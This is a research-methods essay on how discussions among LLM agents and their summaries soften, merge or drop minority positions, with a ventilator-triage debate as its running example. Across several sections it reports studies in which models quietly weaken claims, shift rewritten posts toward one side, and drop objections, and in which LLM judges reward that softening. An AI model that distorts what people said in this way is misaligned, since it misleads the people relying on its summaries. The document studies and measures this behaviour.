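Some of this stability may come from the design. Each model wrote its reply and recorded its choice in the same output, which could encourage it to keep the two consistent. The first answers also stayed in view. Qian also tested whether support for a position could weaken without changing the choice. After an objection from a peer, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated its earlier statement "mostly agree" instead of "completely agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability that it would choose the same option barely changed. A private probe on values should therefore measure how strongly a position is held as well as which position it is, or it will miss an opponent whose commitment is weakening.

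Models also differ in how readily they yield. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models judge everyday moral dilemmas. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of dilemmas, while its partner did so in only 0.6%. Their consensus would depend more on which model yields than on which argument was better. If different models play the ventilator agents, the experimenter should rerun the discussion with the models' sides swapped.

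A discussion can also shift every participant's position in the same direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model rated the dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which talked for six rounds and then reflected privately. In "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, models gave higher ratings in groups than alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas involving indirect harm.

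The private reflection at the end makes mere public compliance a less likely explanation. But the comparison model rated alone and didn't have six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift may come from extra reasoning. The groups also had instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Because each group consisted of copies of one model, the study can't show what happens to a minority that starts out with a different view.

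*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a prompt similar to the ventilator case. The model must choose whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should receive hospital care first in a pandemic, and the prompt includes the answer it supposedly gave before. In a separate experiment, one agent rates a dilemma, hears from three peers and rates it again. An experimenter could combine the two methods by planting an earlier answer and then checking whether the model keeps it after hearing from peers.

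Assigned stances need particular care because an agent told to oppose priority may drift back to the underlying model's default answer. Wan and colleagues asked each model their yes-or-no questions directly and compared its answer with the majority answer its copies reached after discussion. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases. Random guesses would match about half the time if yes and no were equally common, so the model's default answer seems to explain some of the convergence, but far from all of it.

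Reversing the starting split helps to separate this pull from pressure by the majority. One set of ventilator discussions starts with seven supporters and three opponents, and another starts with the numbers swapped. If the smaller side shrinks in both, pressure from the majority is probably the cause. If the opponents shrink even when they start with seven, the model or the arguments favour priority regardless of which side is larger.

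### One number for the whole group

Individual records answer questions about Agent 8, but comparing hundreds of discussions requires a group measure. Stance entropy measures how evenly a group is spread across the possible stances:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of agents with a given stance, and the sum runs over all the stances. For seven supporters and three opponents, H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and unanimity gives 0. With two possible stances, the maximum is 0.69, which occurs when the group is split five to five.

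Entropy doesn't depend on which side has the majority, so a group that goes from seven supporters and three opponents to three supporters and seven opponents still scores 0.61. It also doesn't depend on who holds each view, so the score would be the same if all three opponents became supporters and three of the original supporters became opponents.

Wan and colleagues use stance entropy in DelibTrace, a framework that also tracks the facts behind each position. They took 710 ethics cases from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 cases from news articles on public issues. Agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 discussed each case for three rounds. In some set-ups every agent received every message, while in others messages passed along a chain or a branching tree.

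With GPT-4.1 agents, stance entropy fell steadily from round to round. Facts also disappeared from the discussions. GPT-5 had divided the background to each case into short facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgement. By round three, between 22% and about 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's output, depending on the model, the type of case and the set-up. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

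Repetition alone doesn't explain the loss. In a control on the news cases, GPT-4.1 agents that went through three rounds without hearing from each other lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion.

DelibTrace has only two stance labels, yes and no, so it cannot record a hedged position. If an agent that opposes priority writes "I still see problems, but I could live with this", the scorer has to label it a supporter or an opponent. The supporter label lowers the entropy as if the agent had fully changed sides, while the opponent label leaves the score unchanged even though the agent's opposition has weakened.

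Adding a third label solves that problem but changes what the entropy means. Suppose two of the three opponents become undecided, leaving seven supporters, two undecided agents and one opponent. Entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.80, even though the number of opponents has fallen from three to one. An analyst interested in the minority should report the count for each label next to the entropy.

Agents can also keep a stance but stop stating the reason for it. When Wan and colleagues prompted agents to be stubborn, the groups kept much more of their stance diversity, but the share of facts they kept changed only slightly. Similarly, three ventilator agents might still write "I oppose this" in the last round without mentioning that age doesn't change a life's worth. A summariser working from that round could report their opposition but not the reason for it, so each round needs a separate record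 of the reason.

### Measuring opinion change among people

Researchers compare human participants with a control group that answers the same survey twice without joining the discussion, because they cannot copy a person and rerun the discussion without peers. Goyal and colleagues analysed two discussion events of this kind that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 event, about the metaverse, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 71 opinion questions. The 2023 event, about generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 44 questions. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

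The researchers used three measures. The change in variance shows whether opinions became more or less spread out. Mean reversion is the correlation between people's first answers and the change in their answers, with the sign reversed, so it is high when people with extreme views move towards the middle. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap, so it is 1 when every pair keeps its order.

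Suppose four people rate priority for the young at 9, 7, 3 and 1. After one discussion they give 7, 6, 4 and 3, and after another they give 4, 7, 6 and 3. Both discussions end with the same set of numbers, so variance falls by 75% in each. In the first, everyone has moved halfway to the average and the rank correlation is 1. In the second, the strongest supporter has dropped below two others, so two of the six pairs have swapped order and the correlation is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. Only the rank correlation shows that people have changed places, which matters if a summary names the people who objected.

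Participants in the real discussions changed rank more than the control group did. Their rank correlation was lower on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023. But most of the reordering also occurred in the control group, which had no discussion. In 2022 the median correlation was only 0.30 in that group, against 0.25 among participants. Human answers to a repeated survey are evidently unstable too, and without a control group, researchers would have attributed nearly all of that movement to deliberation.

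The same caution applies to the other measures. In 2022, mean reversion was 0.59 among participants and 0.58 in the control group, and random answers would give about 0.71, so little can be concluded from a high value alone. Variance fell slightly on almost every question in the control group, whereas among participants it rose on 28 of the 71 questions and fell on the rest. Discussion evidently moved people's answers closer together on some issues and further apart on others.

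Goyal and colleagues also linked their stance labels from the 2021 student discussions to later survey answers. They turned the labels into scores from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support) and averaged them for each proposal in each group. Where the average was one point higher, the group's mean opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on the 0-to-10 scale. The link was stronger when speakers backed their statements with examples or anecdotes.

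This doesn't prove that the statements changed anyone's mind. The 2021 event had no control group, and the briefing materials could have influenced both what people said and how they later answered. The pattern also held, at 1.19 points, among participants who had said nothing about the proposal, who made up 28% of a group on average. A transcript doesn't record these participants' stances, so an analyst who counts only the speakers can miss both their initial views and any change in them.

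## Hedges and softened wording

A participant can oppose priority for younger patients in every round but express that opposition less strongly over time. "I oppose this" becomes "I still have doubts about this", and the summary reports "some concerns". A coder would label both of the participant's statements "oppose", so the stance labels don't show the change. To detect it, an analyst has to look at hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "might", "some concerns" or "in certain cases".

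### What a hedge is for

Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, review research on hedging in science, medicine, law and informal talk. People hedge to show how certain they are, but also to head off objections, save face, build rapport and signal that they are open to correction. Four of these jobs matter most in a value discussion:

| What the hedge does | Invented utterance | What it tells us about the speaker |
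|---|---|---|
| Marks uncertainty | "Perhaps age should count. I can't decide." | Undecided |
| Limits scope | "Age should not decide this, at least among adults." | Firmly opposed, but only for adults |
| Is polite | "I may be missing something, but I can't accept this." | Firmly opposed |
| Avoids commitment | "Some people might find this unfair." | Nothing certain |

The same hedged sentence can express firm opposition or real indecision. If an agent writes "I'm not sure we should put younger patients first" after privately telling the experimenter that it firmly opposes the policy, the sentence is a polite refusal. An undecided agent could write the same words and mean them literally. Earlier turns help distinguish the two, as does the response to a compromise, which an undecided agent is more likely to accept.

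Coders should score the strength of the wording as a reader would understand it, again without seeing the private answers. If Agent 8's sentence gets a weak score but the agent's private answer is still strongly opposed, the softening happened in the discussion, not in the summary.

### Counting hedge words

The easiest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list of hedges. Quensel and colleagues merged several existing lists, searched each argument for the listed words and used simple grammatical rules to discard those that weren't hedges in context. One of their examples shows why this is risky for value questions. The writer argues that flu vaccination should not be mandatory because people should have the right to decide about their own health. The program marked "believe" and "should" as hedges, so this plain statement of opposition scored about 12 hedges per 100 words.

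People usually state a position on a value question with "should", so a list of hedges for the ventilator discussion would have to leave that word out. A list also misses softening that involves no hedge, as in "The group discussed fairness", which contains no weak words and conveys no opposition.

A revision can remove a hedge and still weaken the writer's position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise student essays from 2021. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, prompted to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps", which made the sentence look firmer. But it also added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently, and it changed the student's reason to say that the drawbacks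 did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion.

Scores from a language model can match human ratings better than word counts do, but not by enough to replace human checks. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) measured conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. Hedging is one of its markers. They had a model score several such features, and the combined score correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for an existing software package that counts wording features.

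### Rubrics for an LLM judge

A rubric gives the judge written questions and a scale for answering them. The rubric in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on whether a summary keeps the certainty of its source. Four of them cover only overconfidence, such as whether the summary omits words like "may" or "suggests". Those four would catch a summary that turned "I lean against this" into "one agent rejected this", but not one that turned three firm objections into "some concerns". To measure softening, the analyst has to add a question on whether the summary includes a hedge that the speaker didn't use.

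Another problem is combining several errors in one score. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), a judge rates from 0 to 10 whether a summary preserves opinions "without reversal, dilution, or flattening". A low score could mean that the summary reports the three opponents as supporters or only that it makes them sound milder, and these errors need different corrections.

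In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) label eight ways a summary can treat a claim, and report good agreement for their LLM judge (a kappa of 0.87). The hedging label applies when a summary changes "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". This rule needs adapting for group discussions, where a summary has to say who holds each view. "Three agents argued that every life has equal worth" only attributes the view, while "three agents alleged" also casts doubt on it.

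Rewriting an unclear rubric doesn't guarantee better labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. The paper suggests using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, then a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

### Comparing a statement with its rendering

The most informative method is to compare a participant's statement with the passage that reports it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for research papers in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. An LLM coder lists the claims in an original paragraph and records whether a rewrite keeps, strengthens, weakens, retracts or drops each claim, or limits it to the settings the researchers tested.

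It helps to score five things separately in a discussion. Suppose Agent 8 writes, "Three of us firmly oppose priority for younger patients in every case, because age doesn't change a life's worth," and the summary reads, "Some participants had reservations about using age as the main criterion."

| What to compare | Agent 8's statement | The summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Opposed | Opposed | Kept |
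| Strength, from −3 to +3 | −3 | −1 | Softened by 2 |
| Holders or numbers | Three agents | "Some participants" | Number lost |
| Reason | Age doesn't change a life's worth | None | Lost |
| Scope | Every case | Age as the main criterion | Narrowed |

A committee member could easily overlook the change in scope and conclude that the opponents would accept age as a tie-break, which they had ruled out.

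*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) similarly separates direction from strength. One measure checks whether a proposal's net support or net opposition in the debate is preserved in the summary, and a stricter one checks whether its strength in the summary is within a set error of its strength in the debate. Strength here depends on the arguments for and against a proposal, so a summary could soften the wording and still pass both checks.

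When the original and its rendering have the same direction, softening is the absolute value of the original score minus the absolute value of the rendering's score. In the example, the opponents go from −3 to −1 and the seven supporters stay at +2, so softening is 2 for the minority and 0 for the majority.

The summary's overall tone would not reveal this difference. Average strength across the ten agents falls from (7 × 2 + 3 × 3) ÷ 10 = 2.3 to (7 × 2 + 3 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.7, but it would also fall to 1.7 if the summary softened every position by 0.6. That uniform softening would make the whole discussion sound calmer but leave the opponents more emphatic than the supporters, as they were. The unequal summary makes the opponents sound half as committed as the supporters, so the committee would misjudge where the strongest resistance is.

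A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the summariser favoured the majority. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a summary that pulls every position towards the group's average by the same proportion:

new position = average + c × (old position − average)

The ventilator group's average is +0.5. If c is 0.5, the supporters move from +2 to +1.25 and the opponents from −3 to −1.25. The majority's position softens by 0.75 and the minority's by 1.75, although the same rule applies to everyone. The average always lies closer to the larger group, so the smaller one has further to move. In the earlier example the supporters didn't move at all, so this kind of averaging can't explain the result.

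The same paper treats distorted numbers as a separate error. A summary could report both positions at full strength but describe the three opponents as "one or two". This would not count as softening on the −3 to +3 scale, which is another reason to score numbers in their own row.

Judge error can also look like softening. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) finds that rewriting a political statement without changing its meaning can alter a model's judgement of it. Analysts can estimate this effect by having the judge score equally firm paraphrases of the original statements. If paraphrases of a −3 statement average −2.6, then about 0.4 points of a 2-point shift toward neutral probably comes from the judge.

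### What rewriting does to hedges

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) compared the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with summaries by a small language model. Relative to length, the summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that". Formal hedges, such as "in some cases", became slightly more common, but hedging fell overall. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries didn't simply sound more confident.

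The loss of spoken hesitation probably carries over to transcripts of human meetings. It may matter less for AI agents, whose messages already tend to read like formal prose. The study counted words across whole transcripts, so it can't show whether any particular claim became weaker.

Hedging didn't change significantly when a model selected original sentences from the transcript without rewording them. Quoting the opponents should likewise preserve how firmly they spoke, but the summary may still omit them. In a check of eight videos, the selection included only 23% of the relevant sentences.

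Liao and colleagues tracked individual claims and found that how often models soften them depends heavily on the prompt. They gave models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When the prompt asked only for polishing, models softened 3% to 11% of the claims. Under three prompts that mentioned peer review, they softened 14% to 33%. A request for a summary that will "stand up to the committee's questions" might similarly lead a model to soften what the ventilator opponents said.

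Some of the changes in that study were improvements. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. Where both considered a claim overstated or contradicted, they judged every change to it warranted. This defence doesn't apply to summaries of people's views. If an opponent overstates the case against priority, the summary should still report how strongly they put it.

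*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on opinions. The researchers asked nine models to improve posts on contested topics, including tweets from the 2016 stance competition, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after rewriting, and in the main analysis kept only rewrites that stayed on the same side. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and most other models showed similar patterns.

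A shift of that kind makes opponents sound milder and supporters sound stronger, even though nobody changes sides. It depends on the topic and not on who is in the minority, so swapping the starting split can reveal it here too. If a summariser softens the opponents even when they are the majority, it probably leans towards priority. Asking the model for its own opinion is a weaker test, because opinion and shift were only moderately correlated (0.41). On atheism, for example, the models expressed a positive view but tended to move posts the other way.

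The scores in this study came from classifiers that compare a text with typical supportive and opposed posts. If supporters' tweets are generally more upbeat, an upbeat rewrite could score as more supportive even if its claim stayed the same. The direction of the shifts is therefore better evidence than their exact size.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a language model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants who could use the model chose how much to rely on it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

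Zahraei and colleagues had 22 versions of language models summarise short documents that each made one main claim. When asked directly for a summary, every model reported the claim faithfully in at least 86.6% of cases on moral, political and unsettled scientific subjects. A discussion among ten agents is harder to summarise because the summary has to fit several positions. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites Lei and colleagues (2024), who found that models summarising many opinions can amplify the majority's polarity and weaken the minority's.

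### How readers and models interpret hedges

A strength score of −1 for "some participants had reservations" assumes that readers understand the phrase in roughly the same way. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead represent the spread of readers' interpretations of a hedged statement with a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α ÷ (α + β), is the average probability that readers give to the statement being true. A larger α + β means that readers agree more closely.

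For example, two phrases with parameters (6, 4) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a mean of 0.6. Most readers of the first phrase would give a value fairly near 0.6. Many readers of the second would take the statement as almost certainly true, and others as almost certainly false.

Yeh and colleagues studied factual answers and used language models instead of human readers to score their list of hedge phrases. For a value question, the analyst should ask people how strongly the participants seem to oppose the policy. If five committee members read the sentence about reservations, they might all answer −1, or they might answer −3, −2, 0, 0 and 0. Both sets average −1, but in the second, three of the five readers haven't noticed any opposition.

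People and models can also value hedges differently. In Liao's study, four PhD students rated how certain the authors seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs scored 4.35, while its rewrites addressing likely reviewer criticism scored 3.38 and were harder for the students to read. Two AI reviewers gave those rewrites higher marks. When the researchers deleted only the added qualifications from such rewrites by four models, the overall mark fell by 0.82 points out of 10. An LLM judge that rates the quality of a summary may therefore reward the softening that the analyst is trying to detect.

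### When a tentative view sounds firm

Summaries can also make claims stronger than they were in the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that model summaries often contained broader conclusions than the original research texts, and that asking for a faithful summary made this worse. Claude models were an exception. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries of news generally reduced negative emotion. When they increased it, they had usually condensed the criticism and dropped most of the context that moderated it.

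In the ventilator discussion, an agent might write, "I lean against this, but I could accept it between patients with equal chances." If the summary says that the agent "rejected priority for younger patients", the committee won't see a possible compromise, and the agent will look more rigid than it was. Its stance might move from −1 to −3 on the strength scale, which is a softening of −2.

Negative scores can cancel positive ones in an average. Suppose the three opponents speak at −3, −3 and −1, and the summary reports all of them at −2. Their softening scores are 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.33, even though the summary misreports all three positions. A report should therefore give the numbers of softened and strengthened positions as well as the average.

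### Whether softer wording helps the discussion

There is a serious case for some softening when the summary goes back to the group, because blunt wording may end a conversation that milder wording would keep going. Isley and colleagues tested this with Reddit comments that told people they had behaved badly. A language model rewrote the comments to be more receptive, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. In a separate experiment, 200 participants compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking for advice would be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting replies from language models, which were already more receptive, raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

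Quensel and colleagues found that comments in online debates were slightly more likely to change the original poster's mind when they contained more hedges, but short debate arguments with more hedges tended to get lower quality ratings. These correlations are weak and don't show that the hedges caused either result.

The Reddit experiment supports politeness that leaves the verdict clear, which doesn't justify replacing "three agents opposed this" with "some concerns". Unlike the person who asked Reddit for advice, an ethics committee needs to know from the summary how much opposition remains.

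Asking a model to write more receptively can change its verdict as well as its tone. When Isley and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash this instruction, both shifted their judgements towards the person asking. When the models instead wrote their answer first and then revised only its manner, their judgements barely moved, and their writing still became much more receptive. A summariser could likewise list each position with its strength, holders, reason and scope before adjusting the tone. Evaluators can then use the paired score to compare the finished text with that list.

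## Finding a view that the summary leaves out

An analyst scores softening by comparing a participant's statement with the sentence in the summary that reports it. When the summary leaves the view out, there is no sentence to compare. LLM judges are better at checking whether a summary contains a specific claim than at reading the transcript and the summary and answering "Is anything missing?", which they do badly.

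### Why the open question works badly

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice missing text. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. The researchers scored the answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both overlooked lines and lines wrongly reported as missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0.

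Models detected inserted lines far more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems at the same rate as they had deleted lines, the three models they tested found nearly all of the insertions, with F1 scores of about 99.5. Those models had scored between 30 and 74 on poems with deleted lines. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that they would have trouble finding a single objection left out of an otherwise complete summary.

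Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to look up relevant parts of a text. Each word in the text has a "key" that the model can match, but a deleted line has none. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker that shows where to look would help any reader. The markers also can't solve the problem in practice, since anyone who could place them would already know what the summary omits.

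The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle such a mechanical task better. A more recent study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found the same gap in a setting closer to a discussion summary, using notes that AI tools write from recordings of medical consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct and one flawed version. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

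The researchers tried eight designs for an LLM judge and measured how often each one scored the flawed note below its correct twin, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts. The task is even harder for a judge that sees only one note. Two designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete notes.

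Prompting the judge to look for omissions helped little. An explicit instruction to report them roughly doubled one judge's detection rate, to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Allowing more reasoning improved results with some prompts, but the gap in detection between added and missing facts remained.

### What separate checks recover

Fox and colleagues then changed the task. One model listed the facts in the consultation without seeing the note. Another removed unsupported and duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. A third step checked whether each fact was in the note. The system flagged a note if any fact graded critical was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Using a single prompt to have a model list the facts and then check each one caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly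 flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

These are improvements, but even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. Fox and colleagues run a judge of this kind commercially, and the physician who validated their results co-wrote the paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped more than supplying the list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on missing facts rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into one coverage score lost much of the gain. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, so complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with a missing fact averaged 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, the averaged score caught 7.6% of the flawed notes in one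 test, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

People also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and a similar share of other errors. A human coder checking a summary for a lost objection should therefore also work from a list.

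### From clinical facts to value positions

The reason for making a list applies to any subject. "Agent 8 opposed priority because age does not change a life's worth" is a factual claim about the discussion, even though Agent 8's view is a value judgement. A judge can check whether the summary includes that claim without deciding whether Agent 8 was right.

The clinical error rates don't apply to summaries of discussions, and they didn't even hold for real clinical notes. Among notes from commercial products, the system with separate checks flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those that an earlier review had cleared. *One note in three* (2026), the companion study of those products, concludes that users have to use their own data to reset the threshold for flagging a note. For discussions, that means having people check a sample of summaries first.

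Grading importance is also harder. Without written criteria, two models grading the same clinical details agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a rubric, agreement between two graders was 0.66, although the models and items were also different. Clinical graders can ask what would happen to the patient if a fact were lost. A value discussion has no comparable test, and a model might treat a reason as unimportant because only one agent gave it. The codebook should therefore define a critical claim regardless of how many participants support it, for example as any position on the target that a participant still held at the end, together with the main reason for it.

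The most worrying clinical result came from 57 pairs in which the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left another mention of it elsewhere in the note. The rule about critical facts caught none of these deletions, and the single prompt caught four. Sometimes the loss was slight, since a careful reader could still find the information. In a summary of opinions, a similar mistake could be serious. If the summary reads, "Supporters of priority agreed that every life has equal worth", it includes the opponents' reason, but the reader can't tell that anyone used it against the policy. The checker therefore has to test whether the summary attributes the claim to the right side, as well as whether the claim appears.

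### Building and marking the list

For the ventilator discussion, the procedure has four steps:

1. Someone who has not seen the summary goes through the transcript one turn at a time and writes down every claim and every reason, with the number of the turn.
2. They merge two entries only if both speakers take the same side and would accept the same wording. A claim that one agent made once stays on the list.
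3. They record which agents made each claim, and whether those agents had withdrawn it by the end.
4. A coder or an LLM judge takes one claim at a time, looks for it in the summary, and copies out the sentence that supports the mark.

Each claim gets one of five marks: stated, softened, merged into a general remark, explicitly rejected or absent. These match the outcomes described at the start for a minority position. The paired score measures how much strength a softened claim has lost.

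Coverage is the share of claims that a reader could recognise from the summary. It counts stated claims, and explicitly rejected ones if the summary describes them correctly, but not merged or absent claims. Whether to count softened claims is a matter of judgement, and the strict version used here doesn't count them.

Imagine that the seven supporters made eight different claims and the summary states seven of them. The three opponents made four claims, which fared worse:

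| Opponents' claim | Made by | What the summary contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients should not get priority | Agents 8, 9 and 10 | "Some participants had reservations." | Softened |
| Age does not change a life's worth | Agents 8, 9 and 10 | "All participants valued fairness." | Merged |
| The hospital should use a lottery | Agent 9 | "The group considered a lottery and did not adopt it." | Explicitly rejected |
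| Older people may avoid the hospital if they expect to come last | Agent 10 | Nothing | Absent |

The summary covers 8 of the 12 claims, or 67%. It covers 7 of the majority's 8 claims (88%) and 1 of the minority's 4 (25%). The overall figure could hide even worse treatment of the minority, because a summary that included all 8 of the majority's claims and none of the minority's would also score 67%.

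Counting softened claims as covered would double minority coverage to 50%, so a report needs to state which rule it used. It should also give the counts, because with only four claims, changing one mark moves minority coverage by 25 percentage points. Under either rule, the table shows that the committee will learn of a rejected lottery but not that three agents opposed the policy outright.

### When the list loses the minority first

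Coverage scores can look much better if the extraction step makes the same omissions as the summary. If the lottery had been the opponents' only claim on the list, the same summary would have covered eight of nine claims, or 89%, and minority coverage would have been 100%. The risk is higher when one model both extracts the claims and writes the summary, since it may miss the same remarks twice.

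Prompting a model for "the main points" can cause this error, because the model may treat "main" as "frequent". Merging claims can cause it too. The opponents say that age doesn't change a life's worth, and a supporter says that everyone deserves an equal chance to grow old. Combining these into "all patients deserve fair treatment" creates a claim that all ten agents share and removes the disagreement. The sentence "All participants valued fairness" in a summary then counts as full coverage.

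Fox and colleagues provide some evidence that extraction can be accurate. Their system recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for invented consultations. But that figure covers only the 27 of 30 extractions that passed a quality check, and clinical facts are more clear-cut than a guarded objection that one agent makes in passing.

The safest response is to test the extraction on the discussion at hand. If coders have already labelled the utterances for stance, every utterance marked as opposition should match at least one claim on the list. An unmatched utterance either repeats an existing claim, in which case the analyst can link the two, or makes a claim that the extraction missed. The private answers provide another check. An agent that told the experimenter it opposed priority, and voiced that view in the discussion, should be listed as a holder of at least one opposing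 claim.

Analysts can also test the extraction by adding an objection, such as "Nobody may know the age of an unconscious patient", to 20 copies of the transcript, with one agent making it once in each copy. If the objection reaches the list in 14 of the 20, the extraction is losing about 30% of such remarks, and a coverage score computed from the list will not reflect that loss. Repeating the test with a hedged version of the objection, and with an objection that several agents share, shows whether tentative or rare views are more likely to be left out.

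For a sample of discussions, two people should build the list independently. They will probably disagree more than they expect. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, had pairs of annotators mark the key points in political opinion articles and in summaries of them. On average, 92% of the points one annotator marked in a summary matched the other's, compared with 67% for the articles. The comparison covered only five documents, but it suggests that deciding what a source contains is harder than deciding what a short summary contains. The final list should combine both people's entries, because keeping only the shared ones would discard points that only the more attentive reader noticed.

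A list can also be too long. Fox and colleagues tried a simple version that checked about 62 unreviewed facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Some pruning is necessary, but the person doing it should delete only duplicates and claims nobody made. Deciding whether a claim is too minor to include is a judgement about the summary and belongs at a later stage.

### Changing the transcript and rescoring the summary

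*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes changing one fact in the source, leaving the summary alone, and measuring whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. This method doesn't require a judge's verdict. If the source reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, and the summary repeats this, changing the source to "nearly two thirds" should lower the summary's probability. The change should have less effect on a summary that never mentions the figure.

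The model reads the source and assigns a probability to each token of the summary, a token being a word or part of a word. The score is

change = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the altered source

For example, if the average falls from −1.20 to −1.35, the change of 0.15 suggests that the summary depends on the fact. If it falls only to −1.21, the change of 0.01 suggests that the summary leaves the fact out. Because one replacement may be unusual, the researchers average the change over up to three replacements.

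They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one contained a chosen fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than one with it. Across four models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. The best method that only compares texts, an entailment model, reached 0.64. When the researchers used replacements meant for other examples, AUROC fell almost to chance, so the score responds to the particular fact.

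The score also responds to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in one source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless paraphrases, AUROC fell to 0.59–0.62, from 0.71–0.78 for the unadjusted score with a single replacement. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from shared words. A summariser that reports the opponents' view faithfully in its own words could appear to have left it out.

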